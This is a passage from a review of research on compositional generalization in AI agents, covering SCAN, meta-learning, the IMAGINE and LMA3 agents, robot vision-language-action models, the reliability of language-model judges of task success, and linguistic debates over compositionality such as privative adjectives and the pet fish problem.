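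The largest of seven models solved 79.6 per cent of ordinary new boards. It solved only 55.3 per cent of a set in which Qi and colleagues varied how much the moves interfered with each other, and 15.8 per cent of the hardest part of that set. Its success rate returned to roughly the ordinary level when they either limited the interference or gave the model all the moves except the last. The models were small and had no other training, so these figures don't show the most that current AI can do.

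"Grow red cactus" is closer to this kind of task than to a SCAN command, because it specifies only an outcome, and the agent has to work out that it should fetch water.

### Practice at learning small languages

Six years after SCAN, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) reported a method that solves the "jump" test with a standard Transformer. Lake and Baroni trained the network on many small artificial languages, one after another. In each language, the network received example phrases with their meanings and had to interpret new phrases. Because the words' meanings changed each time, memorizing them did not help, and the network had to learn to infer meanings from examples and combine them.

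Lake and Baroni compared a network trained this way with 25 people. Everyone studied 14 examples in which nonsense phrases stood for rows of coloured circles. "Dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", so "dax fep" would mean three red circles. People interpreted 80.7 per cent of the new phrases exactly as the underlying rules required, and the network 82.4 per cent. The results are similar partly because Lake and Baroni trained the network to make human-like errors about as often as people had. When they instead took the network's single best response each time, the best of ten training runs made no errors.

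For SCAN, the network instead learned without any human data, through training that repeatedly swapped the meanings of SCAN's own words. It got 99.78 per cent of the "jump" commands right. It failed completely on the test of longer commands and on new sentence structures in COGS, a similar test of translating English sentences into logical formulas.

Critics dispute that this answers Fodor and Pylyshyn. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) argues that Lake and Baroni do not explain why their training should guarantee systematic behaviour, that the result depends heavily on details of the training data, and that the trained network still behaves unsystematically in some cases. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) also found examples that the network fails to handle compositionally.

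The first objection matters mainly for theories of the mind, since an agent can interpret a sentence correctly even if nothing guaranteed that it would. The second is more serious for an agent that makes up its own goals, because its training may not have prepared it for some of them. Lake and Baroni acknowledge this limit of their method. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) suggests two ways to view it. People may be able to handle unfamiliar kinds of combination, in which case the network is a poor model of them, or people too may be able to combine ideas only in ways that experience has prepared them for.

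Lake and Baroni asked 29 other people to guess the meanings of seven nonsense phrases without any examples, and 27 of them gave every phrase a different meaning. Someone with that habit who hears "flower" for the first time in Playground will tend to look for an object that has no name yet, using a process of elimination that the IMAGINE agent lacks.

### Lifting, putting and avoiding

The closest parallel to IMAGINE's results comes from *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019), which placed an agent in a simulated three-dimensional room with everyday objects. The agent received a camera view of what was in front of it and an instruction such as "find a toothbrush", and chose among 26 small movements. Even that simple instruction took about 20 movements to carry out. The program rewarded the agent for acting on the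 right object and ended the episode without a reward if it chose the wrong one.

In the first experiment, the agent learned to find every object but to lift only some of them. Hill and colleagues then told it to lift the others. It had to choose between two objects, pick up the right one and hold it more than half a metre up for two seconds. It succeeded almost every time. In another version, the agent practised lifting all the objects but was told only their colours, as in "lift a green object". It did equally well when it then had to lift them by name.

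The second experiment added a bed and a tray. The agent learned to lift all of the smaller objects and to put some of them on the bed or the tray as instructed. When Hill and colleagues told it to put the remaining objects there, it succeeded over 90 per cent of the time. This takes more steps than lifting, because the agent has to carry the object over the right piece of furniture and drop it without hitting obstacles such as the headboard.

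As Hill and colleagues point out, lifting in this simulation hardly depends on an object's shape. The agent can lift a helicopter in the same way as a pencil, so once it knows which object the noun refers to, it can use the behaviour it already knows. In Playground, "grasp" also works in much the same way across objects, but "grow" does not.

The agent also needed enough variety in training. In a smaller version of the second experiment, it practised putting only three objects on the bed, then had a success rate of 0.63 with seven others. A similar agent that saw the whole of a flat grid from above reached only 0.40. The rate rose to 0.60 when the view moved with the agent and showed only its surroundings. IMAGINE does not face most of these difficulties in Playground.

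Hill and colleagues also tested negation. For "find a box" they rewarded the agent for going to the box, and for "find a not box" they rewarded it for going to the other object in the room. The agent learned the positive instruction for every object but the negative one for only 6, 40 or 100 of them. They then tested it on negative instructions with the remaining nouns:

| Nouns practised with "not" | Accuracy on those nouns | Accuracy on new nouns |
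|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

An agent choosing at random between the two objects in the room would score 0.5. After practising with six nouns, this agent scored lower, so it went more often to the object it was supposed to avoid than to the other one.

Hill and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned "not box" as a name for the other objects it had practised with. Suppose the six were a ball, a box, a car, a hat, a mug and a train. "Not box" would then mean "the ball, the car, the hat, the mug or the train", and "not hat" would have its own list. These lists would give the right answer throughout training, but the agent would have no list for "not pencil", a phrase it hadn't been trained on.

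That explains why a new noun would confuse the agent, but not why the agent would favour the forbidden object. It was probably responding to the rest of the instruction, because it had practised "find a pencil" many times and "find a not pencil" differs only by the word "not".

The agent could recognize pencils and reach them, but it often used those skills to do the opposite of what the instruction meant. An agent that lacked either skill would wander about or pick either object equally often. More practice at moving around would only get this agent to the wrong object faster. If it also judged its own success by the same misreading, it would earn a reward every time it reached the pencil, and practice would strengthen the error. Hill and colleagues' experiment could expose the mistake because they scored the agent by the correct meaning.

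Playground has no word like "not", and every content word in its sentences narrows down what the agent should do. The results on negation are therefore a reason for caution about extending IMAGINE to richer language, but they aren't evidence that its agent misreads its current goals. Even after practice with 100 nouns, the agent in the room got about one in five new negative instructions wrong.

### Sixteen tasks out of 64

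In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied which combinations an agent needs to practise. Their simulated robot arm learns by imitating demonstrations. In each task, it puts one of four objects into one of four containers and then presses one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks.

They trace the drop in performance on new tasks to three sources. A part of the instruction may be more or less common than in training, or missing from it altogether, as when no demonstration includes the mug. Familiar parts may appear in unfamiliar combinations, such as the mug with the red container. And the situations and correct actions that go with an instruction may differ from those in training, for instance because the arm approaches the button from an unusual position. Write $l_i$ for one part of the instruction, $l_{-i}$ for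 the other parts, $z$ for the situation and $a$ for the action, with $p$ for the training distribution and $q$ for the test. If the error on any one example is at most $M$, the difference in average error is at most

$$M\Big(\|q(l_i)-p(l_i)\|_1 + \mathbb{E}\,\|q(l_{-i}\mid l_i)-p(l_{-i}\mid l_i)\|_1 + \mathbb{E}\,\|q(z,a\mid l)-p(z,a\mid l)\|_1\Big)$$

Each term adds up the differences between two sets of probabilities, so it ranges from 0 when they are identical to 2 when they don't overlap.

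Wang and colleagues found that the robot does not need to practise all 64 tasks, as long as its training includes every pair of parts. Sixteen tasks are enough for this. In the following example the rows are objects, the columns are containers, and each cell gives the button to press:

| | Container 1 | Container 2 | Container 3 | Container 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object 1 | A | B | C | D |
| Object 2 | B | C | D | A |
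| Object 3 | C | D | A | B |
| Object 4 | D | A | B | C |

The 16 training tasks put every object into every container once, and used each button once with each object and once with each container. A robot trained on these tasks succeeded in 78.2 per cent of attempts at the other 48. A robot trained on all 64 tasks, with the same total number of demonstrations, succeeded in 78.6 per cent.

The formula doesn't really explain why pairs are enough. Suppose all 64 tasks are equally common in the test. If the robot trains on only four tasks, with no part appearing twice, the second term is 1.875. With the 16 tasks above, it is still 1.5. That drop is modest compared with the jump in success, so the support for covering pairs comes from the experiments, which are fairly convincing. Across 55 training sets, the robot generally did better on a new task when more of that task's three pairs had appeared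 in training.

The robot trained on only four tasks succeeded in just 0.4 per cent of its attempts at the other 60, but it had learned more than that figure suggests. After Wang and colleagues gave it one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, its success rate on those 60 rose to 54.7 per cent. A robot given the same total number of demonstrations without the earlier training did much worse. Before the extra demonstrations, the first robot could evidently already grasp, place and press, but could not choose the right object, container and button when the instruction combined them in a new way. The 54.7 per cent isn't a zero-shot result, because by then the robot had seen every task.

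Pairs matter most when two parts of an instruction together determine an action. In another task, the robot had to put two objects into different containers, but the instruction named only the second container, so the right place for the first object depended on a later part of the instruction. With the same number of training tasks, the robot broke the different-containers rule more often when it had seen fewer combinations of the first object and the second container in training. A version that received only the part of the instruction for the current step could not learn the rule, however much training it had.

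These results are a limited guide to language. The robot received each part of the instruction as a separate code, not as a sentence. In a small test with human demonstrations, it succeeded only about 13 per cent of the time, on new and practised tasks alike.

In Playground, "red" with "tree" and "grow" with "cactus" are both missing pairs. IMAGINE's policy handles "grasp red tree" without practice, so an agent doesn't always need to practise a pair. The agent can check an object's colour without regard to its type. But which supply it should fetch depends on "grow" and "cactus" together, and the policy gets this pair wrong without practice.

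### Robots that can do without the instruction

An agent may also fail to understand a new combination because it never had to attend to the words. Many current robots use vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and produce arm movements. *LangForce* (2026) trained one such model with the instructions hidden. The model still succeeded in 44.6 per cent of attempts across 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for a model that received the instructions. The test scenes resembled the training scenes, and the model could usually infer the task from the scene.

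Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, test robot models when the scene is not a reliable guide to what to do. In one test, the instruction names a visible object other than the one the robot had learned to move in that scene. Two well-known models, OpenVLA and π0, never succeeded, and a third, π0.5, succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues blame the training data, in which a recording of many camera frames comes with only one instruction. They first train the part of the model that controls the arm on images and movements alone, and add language later. Their best version succeeded in 12 to 62 per cent of attempts, depending on the set of tasks.

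Other evidence suggests that such models often have the skills they need. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and adds a separate program that finds the object named in the instruction and guides the gripper to a position from which the model can continue. This raised success on new combinations by up to 56.8 percentage points in simulation and 75 on a real robot. As with the robot that had practised only four tasks, the main problem was selecting the right object, not handling it.

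IMAGINE's reward function has an advantage here because it learns from true and false sentences about the same scene, so it cannot do well by judging the scene alone. *BURGER* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) removes this shortcut differently, by having a robot arm draw on a canvas that always starts blank, so that only the instruction indicates what to draw. After training on 132 kinds of object and 150 pairs, some models could draw a cup to the left of an apple, although that pair had not appeared in training. When asked to draw an unfamiliar kind of object, they made shapeless strokes. The evidence on new pairs is mainly example drawings, and objects were sometimes drawn worse in pairs than alone.

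An agent can get a combination of negative instructions wrong even when it understands each one separately. In *One Word, Different Action*, Liu, Yang and Lei (2026) had four language models choose actions for a robot from a list. A typical instruction was to inspect all the objects except object 2, and not to inspect object 3. Several models were accurate when an instruction contained only one such restriction, but all four were less accurate when it combined them. Three sometimes failed a combined instruction after getting each part right separately, though the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, never did. All four were also better at keeping their choice when only the wording changed than at changing it when the meaning changed. Three of the models are small and date from 2024, so the strongest current models may well do better.

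### Three imagined goals

Together, these experiments suggest that an agent will probably understand a new combination if it has learned each word in several other combinations, if its training made it choose between different sentences in the same scene, and if each word contributes the same thing as before. When two words jointly determine what to do, the agent needs either experience with that pair or some way to discover what works.

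"Grasp red tree" meets all these conditions. The agent has learned "red" with other objects and "tree" with other colours, and the partner's descriptions have taught it to tell true sentences from false ones about the same scene. A red tree is just an object that is both red and a tree, and the agent can pick it up like any other object.

For "grow red cactus", the conditions hold for the outcome, which the reward function can recognize, but not for the actions needed to produce it. What the policy learned from animals is misleading, so the agent has to find what works through practice.

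"Grasp red blue thing" fails the condition that words contribute what they do in known sentences. In every known sentence a colour word excludes objects of the other colours, but if "red" and "blue" both did that here, nothing would be left to grasp. However, if the reward function handles colours as in the worked example of the red tree, it may ignore both the red and the blue in an object's colour. By the simple formula used there, holding a red or blue object would score 0.98 and a green one 0.02. The agent would then have a clear and achievable goal, to pick up something red or blue, and would get better at it with practice, even though nobody had given the sentence that meaning.

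## Language models that write goals and judge success

IMAGINE learns its words from 192 sentences about one small world, which is why "grasp red blue thing" can get a meaning nobody intended. A pretrained language model has learned how people use "red", "blue" and most other words from a large amount of human writing. In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) built an agent called LMA3, in which such a model replaces the word-swapping rule, the partner and the reward function.

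LMA3 used an early version of ChatGPT, far weaker than current models, so its scores are out of date. Its design is still worth studying closely because later agents divide the work in a similar way.

### One model, three jobs

LMA3 acts in CookingWorld, a text-only kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. An episode lasts 25 steps, and at each step the agent picks one of the 30 to 50 actions currently possible, such as "take knife". Every episode starts with the kitchen in the same state.

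ChatGPT receives a different prompt for each job:

| Job | In IMAGINE | In LMA3 |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what the agent did | Scripted partner | A relabeller lists up to ten achievements from the log of the episode |
| Make new goals | Word-swapping rule | A generator combines two to four mastered goals into a larger one |
| Decide whether a goal is achieved | Learned reward function | A judge compares the log with a list of goals |

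The relabeller is prompted for the most interesting or creative achievements, so it leaves out much of what happened. These omissions would ruin IMAGINE's reward function, which treats anything the partner doesn't mention as not achieved. LMA3's judge doesn't learn from the agent's experience, so it doesn't need complete descriptions.

The policy is deliberately crude. For each goal description, the program stores the shortest sequence of actions that has achieved the goal and replays it when the goal comes up again. This works only because the kitchen never changes. An agent that has stored a way to slice the yellow potato has learned nothing about slicing the red one, so LMA3 provides little evidence about whether a policy can generalize systematically. Colas and colleagues chose this method to save money, but their experiments still took about 550,000 ChatGPT calls and cost roughly $4,400.

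### A composed goal, from prompt to reward

For the first 4,000 episodes, the agent practises only goals that the relabeller has described and the judge has confirmed. Then the generator starts composing goals, such as "rearrange the yellow apple and yellow potato inside the kitchen cupboard". A composed goal passes through five steps.

1. The program gives the generator the log of the previous episode, which shows what the kitchen contains, and up to 60 goals the agent has already achieved. The prompt includes worked examples, such as doing the dishes by picking up a plate, putting it in the sink and washing it.
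2. The generator returns the new goal with its subgoals. Here they were to pick up the yellow apple, take the yellow potato, place the potato in the kitchen cabinet and place the apple in the cupboard.
3. The program looks up the stored actions for each subgoal and plays them in order. One time in five it breaks off near the end of the chain. The agent then acts at random, favouring actions it has rarely tried, and may stumble on something new.
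4. The relabeller lists what the agent achieved, whether or not the agent was trying to do it.
5. The judge checks the composed goal, the subgoals and the relabeller's list. It answers yes or no for each and gives the step at which the agent succeeded. A goal that passes can become a subgoal in a later chain.

The subgoals show how the generator interpreted the sentence, which IMAGINE's imagined goals never do. Most people would take "rearrange" to mean that the apple and potato are already in the cupboard, but here the subgoals put them there. The judge interprets the goal for itself, using the goal and the log, and could reasonably decide either way.

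Colas and colleagues decided some meanings themselves in the examples they wrote for the judge. In one, "several" means at least two, so an agent that has cooked an onion and a carrot has cooked several ingredients, though many people would require three. Other examples teach the judge to reject a goal involving an omelette, because the game has none, and the goal "do xx", because it makes no sense. IMAGINE has no comparable way to reject "grasp red blue thing".

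The rule of keeping the shortest sequence makes some errors hard to undo. If the judge wrongly accepts a short sequence, it replaces a longer one that works, and the longer one cannot replace it later. The relabeller's examples contain a mistake that could cause this. They mark a potato as cut at step 84, but the log shows that the player has only picked it up by then and cuts it at step 85. A sequence that stopped at step 84 would leave the potato whole. The judge's examples give the correct step.

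### Nine thousand descriptions of one kitchen

In 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected about 9,000 distinct descriptions of things it had done. It learned fewer skills than that, because the relabeller uses synonyms freely, and "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple" count as different goals. Even so, the list includes goals that could not come from swapping words within the game's own vocabulary, such as "waste food" and "tidy up the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer".

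Colas and colleagues also wrote 69 goals, such as slicing the yellow potato or opening the fridge, with exact checks in code. LMA3 had no access to the goals or the checks, but most versions of it learned to achieve a large share of the goals. After training, Colas and colleagues ran the checks on the agents' past behaviour and found successful sequences for 98 per cent of the goals, though the relabeller had sometimes described other things the agents did instead. An agent trained on the 69 goals from the start reached 100 per cent. Colas and colleagues call this test a minimal requirement, and most of the goals are simple.

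A few sentences written by people had a large effect on the agent's goals. The basic relabeller prompt contains about ten simple examples, such as "roast a white onion". When Colas and colleagues replaced them with more elaborate ones, such as "use the oven for the second time", the agent's goals became more varied and more often combined several actions. General words like "ingredient" also became slightly more common. Adding the generator increased variety only a little. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), a study of a language-model agent that sets its own tasks, gives a reason to expect this sensitivity. It notes that the system prompt always constrains such an agent's goals, however vague the prompt is.

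The composed goals covered a narrow range. Colas and colleagues report that they all involved preparing a recipe, with different ingredients or a different property, such as being vegetarian or colourful. The cupboard goal seems to be an exception. They attribute the narrow range to the small kitchen, which is probably part of the explanation, but the relabeller produced thousands of different descriptions of the same kitchen. The generator may also have produced so many recipe goals because kitchens and recipes often appear together in its training text.

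Colas and colleagues did not run IMAGINE in CookingWorld, but they argue that its word-swapping rule would add nothing useful there. If a partner described the 69 goals, the rule could use "cut the apple", "pick up the apple" and "cut the parsley" to produce "pick up the parsley", which is already on the list. It could also produce "open the parsley", which is nonsense. IMAGINE would therefore have no more useful goals than an agent that receives the whole list, and it would also have to learn a reward function.

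This follows almost directly from how they made the list, by pairing each kind of action with the objects it suits. Swapping one word at a time can't add any sensible goals to such a list. It could add some in Playground because the experimenters had withheld 56 reachable sentences from the partner. The argument shows that word-swapping is useless once somebody has written down all the sensible combinations, which is feasible in a small kitchen but not in a large world. A stronger objection to IMAGINE is that no number of swaps would turn "pick up the knife" into "tidy up the kitchen".

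### Goals that make sense and goals that people choose

A language model could propose goals that sound like ones a person might have and still misjudge whether an agent had achieved them. Human-sounding goals therefore don't show that the model's test of success accepts what a person would accept.

The first claim largely holds for language models if it means only that people can understand the goals they write. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), GPT-4o invented text-based tasks, from ciphers to legal questions, to test its own abilities. People judged 92.2 per cent of the tasks clear and valid.

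Goals that people can understand may still differ from the ones people would set. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared tasks proposed by people and by a GPT model. People more often suggested doing something with other people or with everyday objects such as pillows and hangers, while the model more often suggested abstract, mental activities such as music and writing. Raters still found the model's tasks more fun and more novel, so asking people whether they like a goal would not have revealed the difference.

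The March 2026 study by Molinaro and colleagues measured choices over time in the potion-brewing game. A surprise test on all six potions followed the rounds of free choice. The figures below are averages over all the people and 50 runs of each model. Centaur is a model trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people.

| Player | Chose the same potion again | Correct recipes during free choice | Correct recipes on the surprise test |
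|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Centaur | 35% | 26% | 17% |

GPT-5 had more than twice the human success rate while it could choose its own potions, but did much worse than people on the test, because it had mostly learned one recipe and repeated it. Success on self-chosen goals is therefore a poor measure of learning when the agent can keep choosing the same goal. (Molinaro and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning; asking it to reason step by step raised its test score only to 32 per cent.)

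Gemini 2.5 Pro is a partial exception. It repeated potions and chose easy ones about as often as people did, but it spread its choices less evenly over the six potions. Its performance also varied less from run to run than people's did from person to person. On a combined measure of performance and choices, no model's runs were as close to the nearest person as people were to one another.

A potion game with six options is very different from a kitchen with thousands of possible goals, and LMA3's generator receives a fresh sample of mastered goals each time, which may discourage repetition. But the results are evidence against assuming that a model will choose goals as a person would because it has read what people write. They don't test the second claim, since the game's rules determined whether a recipe was right.

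### When most attempts fail

Colas and colleagues tested LMA3's judge on 100 trajectories (logs of what the agent did) that people had labelled, 56 as successes and 44 as failures. The judge rejected 9 per cent of the successes and accepted 9 per cent of the failures, so about 93 per cent of the trajectories it rewarded in this sample were successes.

The share of correct rewards depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that truly succeed, $s$ the share of successes the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of failures it accepts. Then

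$$\text{share of rewards that are correct} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

With $s = 0.91$ and $f = 0.09$, 1,000 attempts would give these results:

| Attempts that truly succeed | Correct rewards | False rewards | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 510 | 40 | 93% |
| 20% | 182 | 72 | 72% |
| 5% | 46 | 86 | 35% |
| 1% | 9 | 89 | 9% |

If only 5 per cent of attempts succeed, about two in three rewards are mistakes. These figures are illustrative and were not measured on LMA3. The success rate is probably high for the relabeller's descriptions, because the relabeller lists things it has found in the log. The rows with low success rates are more relevant to a difficult composed goal that the agent has hardly ever achieved, where practice should be most valuable.

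The 35 per cent figure also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same when the goals get harder. Those rates are uncertain even on the original sample. The false positive rate of 9 per cent comes from only four of 44 failed trajectories, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 21 per cent. Over that range, the share of correct rewards in the example would fall from 57 to 18 per cent.

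Evidence from web agents suggests that the assumption can fail badly. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three language-model judges that experts had checked. The judges recognized 84 to 88 per cent of the real successes among the shortest third of the trajectories, but only 18 to 48 per cent among the longest third. Long trajectories can differ in other ways, so length may not be the cause. But if LMA3's judge recognized only 36 per cent of successes on hard goals and still accepted 9 per cent of failures, the 35 per cent in the example would fall to about 17.

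Ameur and colleagues propose correcting for the judge's errors by having people check a random sample of each agent's trajectories. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, correcting the judge's scores with one fixed pair of error rates biased the estimated success rates by up to 24.5 percentage points. With random checks, the bias stayed below 0.3 points for every agent, although a single estimate was still off by about 2 points on average. An autotelic agent could use such checks to estimate how often it really achieves its goals, but not to identify which of its unchecked rewards were wrong.

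### Later agents and their judges

SIMA 2, a game-playing agent from Google DeepMind, combines the same roles using a much stronger model. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes one copy of Gemini that watches the game and proposes tasks that look achievable, and another that scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts.

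Using a small dataset, the team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of videos. This is a sensible way to check whether the judge ranks attempts as people do, but a judge could rank every pair correctly and still set the pass mark too low.

In ASKA, a survival game new to the agent, the team first used a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries and extinguishing a campfire. The agent initially passed fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training it passed them all, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players. The same Gemini judge supplied both the training rewards and these final scores, so some of the improvement could come from learning behaviour that the judge scores highly. Better evidence comes from a separate experiment, in which the agent practised tasks that Gemini proposed and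 then received instructions from people in the game. It progressed much further than the original agent, building a shelter within an hour.

Another approach is to have the model write the test as code. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) had a small language model explore software tools, such as those of an online shop's customer service, and then write tasks for itself. Each task came with a checking program, an example solution and three examples of failure. The system kept a task only if the program accepted the solution and rejected all three failures. Only 5.2 per cent of tasks passed. Training on these tasks raised the model's average success on four existing sets of test tasks from 12.0 to 23.5 per cent. When the same model proposed tasks and judged them without code, success reached only 12.9 per cent.

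One of the researchers labelled 50 attempts by hand for each version of the method. Requiring an example solution removed many impossible tasks but increased the number of false rewards. A check that accepts almost anything will also accept a faulty example solution, so this filter favoured lenient checks, including some that passed an agent that had done nothing. Adding the failure examples removed every false reward from the sample. Many attempts still failed through no fault of the agent, mostly because the task was incomplete. One task was to help return "one of my latest orders", without specifying which. The checking program required a particular order, so it tested for something different from what the task said.

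Code has an advantage over a language-model judge when it can read the exact state of a program. In *OpenComputer* (2026), people labelled 120 attempts at computer tasks. A language-model judge matched their labels on 95, and hard-coded checking programs matched on 113. The judge did worse partly because a nearly correct result can look right on the screen. But fixed rules can be too strict. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which compares 12 language-model judges with experts on more than 1,300 web-agent trajectories, finds that rule-based checks often reject valid solutions.

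Other comparisons with people gave similar results. The judge in *ANCHOR* (2026), which filters artificial training tasks for computer-using agents, agreed with people on 87 of 100 attempts, and most of the disagreements were borderline cases. In the study where GPT-4o invented tasks for itself, the automatic scores had an F1 of 0.86 against human judgements, with more false positives than false negatives and less agreement on very difficult tasks. In *ManiTaskGen* (2025), which used robot tasks, models agreed with people less often about whether an attempt had succeeded than about whether a task was feasible, although people agreed well with one another on both. Proposing a possible goal and recognizing its achievement are evidently separate skills.

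*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result. In its tests, two earlier judges of web tasks counted at least 45 and 22 per cent of failures as successes. The paper's own judge reduced this to between 1 and 8 per cent, and agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another.

Rosset and colleagues' judge first writes a list of criteria from the task, before it receives any record of the attempt. When a model wrote the criteria and scored the attempt in a single step, it tended to fit the criteria to what the agent had done. LMA3's judge has this weakness because it has the log when it interprets the goal. Rosset and colleagues also found that models often add requirements that aren't in the task and then mark the agent down for missing them.

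To decide what counts as success, they ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They assume such a user would forgive a price of $5.95 rounded to $6, but not an unrequested warranty added to a purchase. Other cases are less clear. If someone asks for a restaurant table through one booking website and the agent books it through another, only some users will be satisfied.

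## Whether people agree on what a new goal means

Someone who asked an agent to book a table through one website might be annoyed if it used another, yet still agree that it had booked a table. Whether an agent interprets an imagined goal as people would therefore depends on whether we compare its interpretation with what satisfies people or with what they count as achieving the goal.

### Watering the plants and growing a lamp

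One standard is the literal meaning of the sentence, or what must be true for the agent to have achieved the goal. Another is whether a person who saw the result would describe it with that sentence. A third is what someone who said the sentence would want done.

Suppose someone tells a household robot to water the plants. There are twelve, and one is a cactus whose soil is already too wet.

| What the robot does | Literally true? | Would a person describe it that way? | Wanted? |
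|---|---|---|---|
| Waters all twelve | Yes | Yes | No |
| Waters eleven and skips the cactus | Strictly, no | Yes | Yes |
| Empties a bucket over all twelve and the carpet | Yes | No, "it flooded the room" | No |

The standards also lead to different judgments about "grow red lamp". Taken literally, the goal requires a red lamp to get bigger, which never happens in Playground. If the agent carries water to the lamp, a person watching might say it was watering the lamp, or playing, but not that it had grown one. It is harder to guess what the speaker wanted. Somebody who said "lamp" by mistake for "plant" would want the agent to go to the plant, while somebody playing a pretend game would be delighted to see the lamp get its water, even though the sentence would still be false.

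Colas and colleagues tested IMAGINE against a script that applies Playground's grammar to the final state of an episode, so the reward function's F1 of 0.64 on new goals measures agreement with that script. Most people would presumably accept the script's rules for "grasp" and "grow", which makes the tests fair evidence about literal meaning in that small world. The tests are evidence about how people describe events only if people would describe them as the script does, and no person recites every true sentence about a scene. They can't show what a speaker would want, because the partner never asks for anything.

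### What the parts contribute

Recombined goals rely on compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a phrase follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, informally calls a process compositional if it attends to only two ingredients, basic atoms and a strategy for combining them. The simplest strategy is intersection:

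$$[\![\text{red cat}]\!] = [\![\text{red}]\!] \cap [\![\text{cat}]\!]$$

The double brackets stand for the set of things a word applies to. IMAGINE's reward function does something similar when it checks an object's colour and type together.

Many adjectives work differently. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) gives the example of a small elephant, which is an elephant and an animal but not a small animal. It is small compared with other elephants. An alleged thief may not be a thief. Other combinations remove a property that the noun usually implies, as the title of *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (2025) illustrates.

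Linguists call an adjective subsective if the thing it describes is still an instance of the noun, as a yellow flower is a flower, and privative if it isn't. "Fake" is the standard example of a privative adjective, and a fake dollar bill is indeed not a dollar bill, but a fake watch usually is a watch and tells the time. Ordinary words can also have a privative effect. Hayley Ross's dissertation, *Artificial intelligence and fake reefs*, gives the example of a stone lion, which is not a living lion, and concludes that this effect is not limited to any particular class of adjectives.

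These cases are compatible with compositionality, but only if individual words carry more meaning. Del Pinal (2015), in *Dual Content Semantics, privative adjectives, and dynamic compositionality*, argues that a common noun has two kinds of meaning, one that determines what it applies to and another that doesn't, and that explaining phrases like "fake gun" requires both. On a view like this, "fake" could keep what people associate with guns, such as their appearance, while indicating that the object isn't a gun.

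An IMAGINE agent has much less information to work with. "Cactus" refers to one entry in a list of 32 object types, and the entry doesn't distinguish looking like a cactus from being one. To add a plastic cactus to Playground, the designers would have to give it either the cactus entry or a new one, and that choice would settle in advance whether a fake cactus is a cactus.

Duneau deliberately works with a fragment of English that leaves out idioms, composite nouns and words whose meaning depends on context. Playground's grammar is the same kind of fragment, so good results there give little indication of how an agent would handle the phrases it leaves out.

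### The pet fish problem

Intersection also has trouble with phrases that look perfectly simple. According to the prototype theory of concepts, people represent a category by the features its members tend to have, so that something can be a better or worse example of it. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. If concepts work like this, there should be a rule for getting the typicality of a combination from its parts. Fuzzy set theory, which lets things belong to a set to a degree, offers the minimum:

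$$c_{\text{pet fish}}(x) = \min\big(c_{\text{pet}}(x),\ c_{\text{fish}}(x)\big)$$

Suppose a guppy scores 0.70 as a pet and 0.80 as a fish. The rule takes the lower score, so it gives the guppy 0.70 as a pet fish. But a guppy is a middling pet, a middling fish and an excellent pet fish, so its score as a pet fish should be higher than both. Averaging doesn't help, since an average can't exceed the larger of the two numbers. Osherson and Smith published the example in 1981, and psychologists still call the problem the guppy effect.

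Jerry Fodor, who with Pylyshyn had argued that neural networks lack systematicity, also used the pet fish example against the view that concepts are prototypes. He argued that concepts must be compositional, because people can understand indefinitely many new phrases, and that prototypes aren't. Kamp and Partee suggested in 1995 that prototypes fail to combine mainly in unusual cases that are hard to explain on any theory, and that they might be one property among several in a richer account of concepts. Fodor and Lepore (1996), in *The red herring and the pet fish*, replied that the problem can't be overcome in even the most trivial examples.

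Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Review of Jerry A. Fodor's Concepts Where Cognitive Science Went Wrong*, answer that the argument depends on two assumptions, both of which a prototype theorist can reject. The first is that a complex concept must get its meaning in the same way as its parts. Fodor himself doesn't follow this rule. On his theory, the concept of a dog refers to dogs because dogs reliably cause people to think of that concept, but the concept of a dog owner is built by combining simpler concepts. The second assumption is that a concept is nothing more than a prototype. Many psychologists instead distinguish a concept's core, which fixes what it applies to, from the identification procedure people use to recognize examples quickly, and on this view only the cores need to combine.

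It is harder to say what the cores consist of. The traditional answer is definitions, but Fodor denies that most words have them. Laurence and Margolis suspect that cores have no internal structure at all, which would combine Fodor's theory with the one he was attacking.

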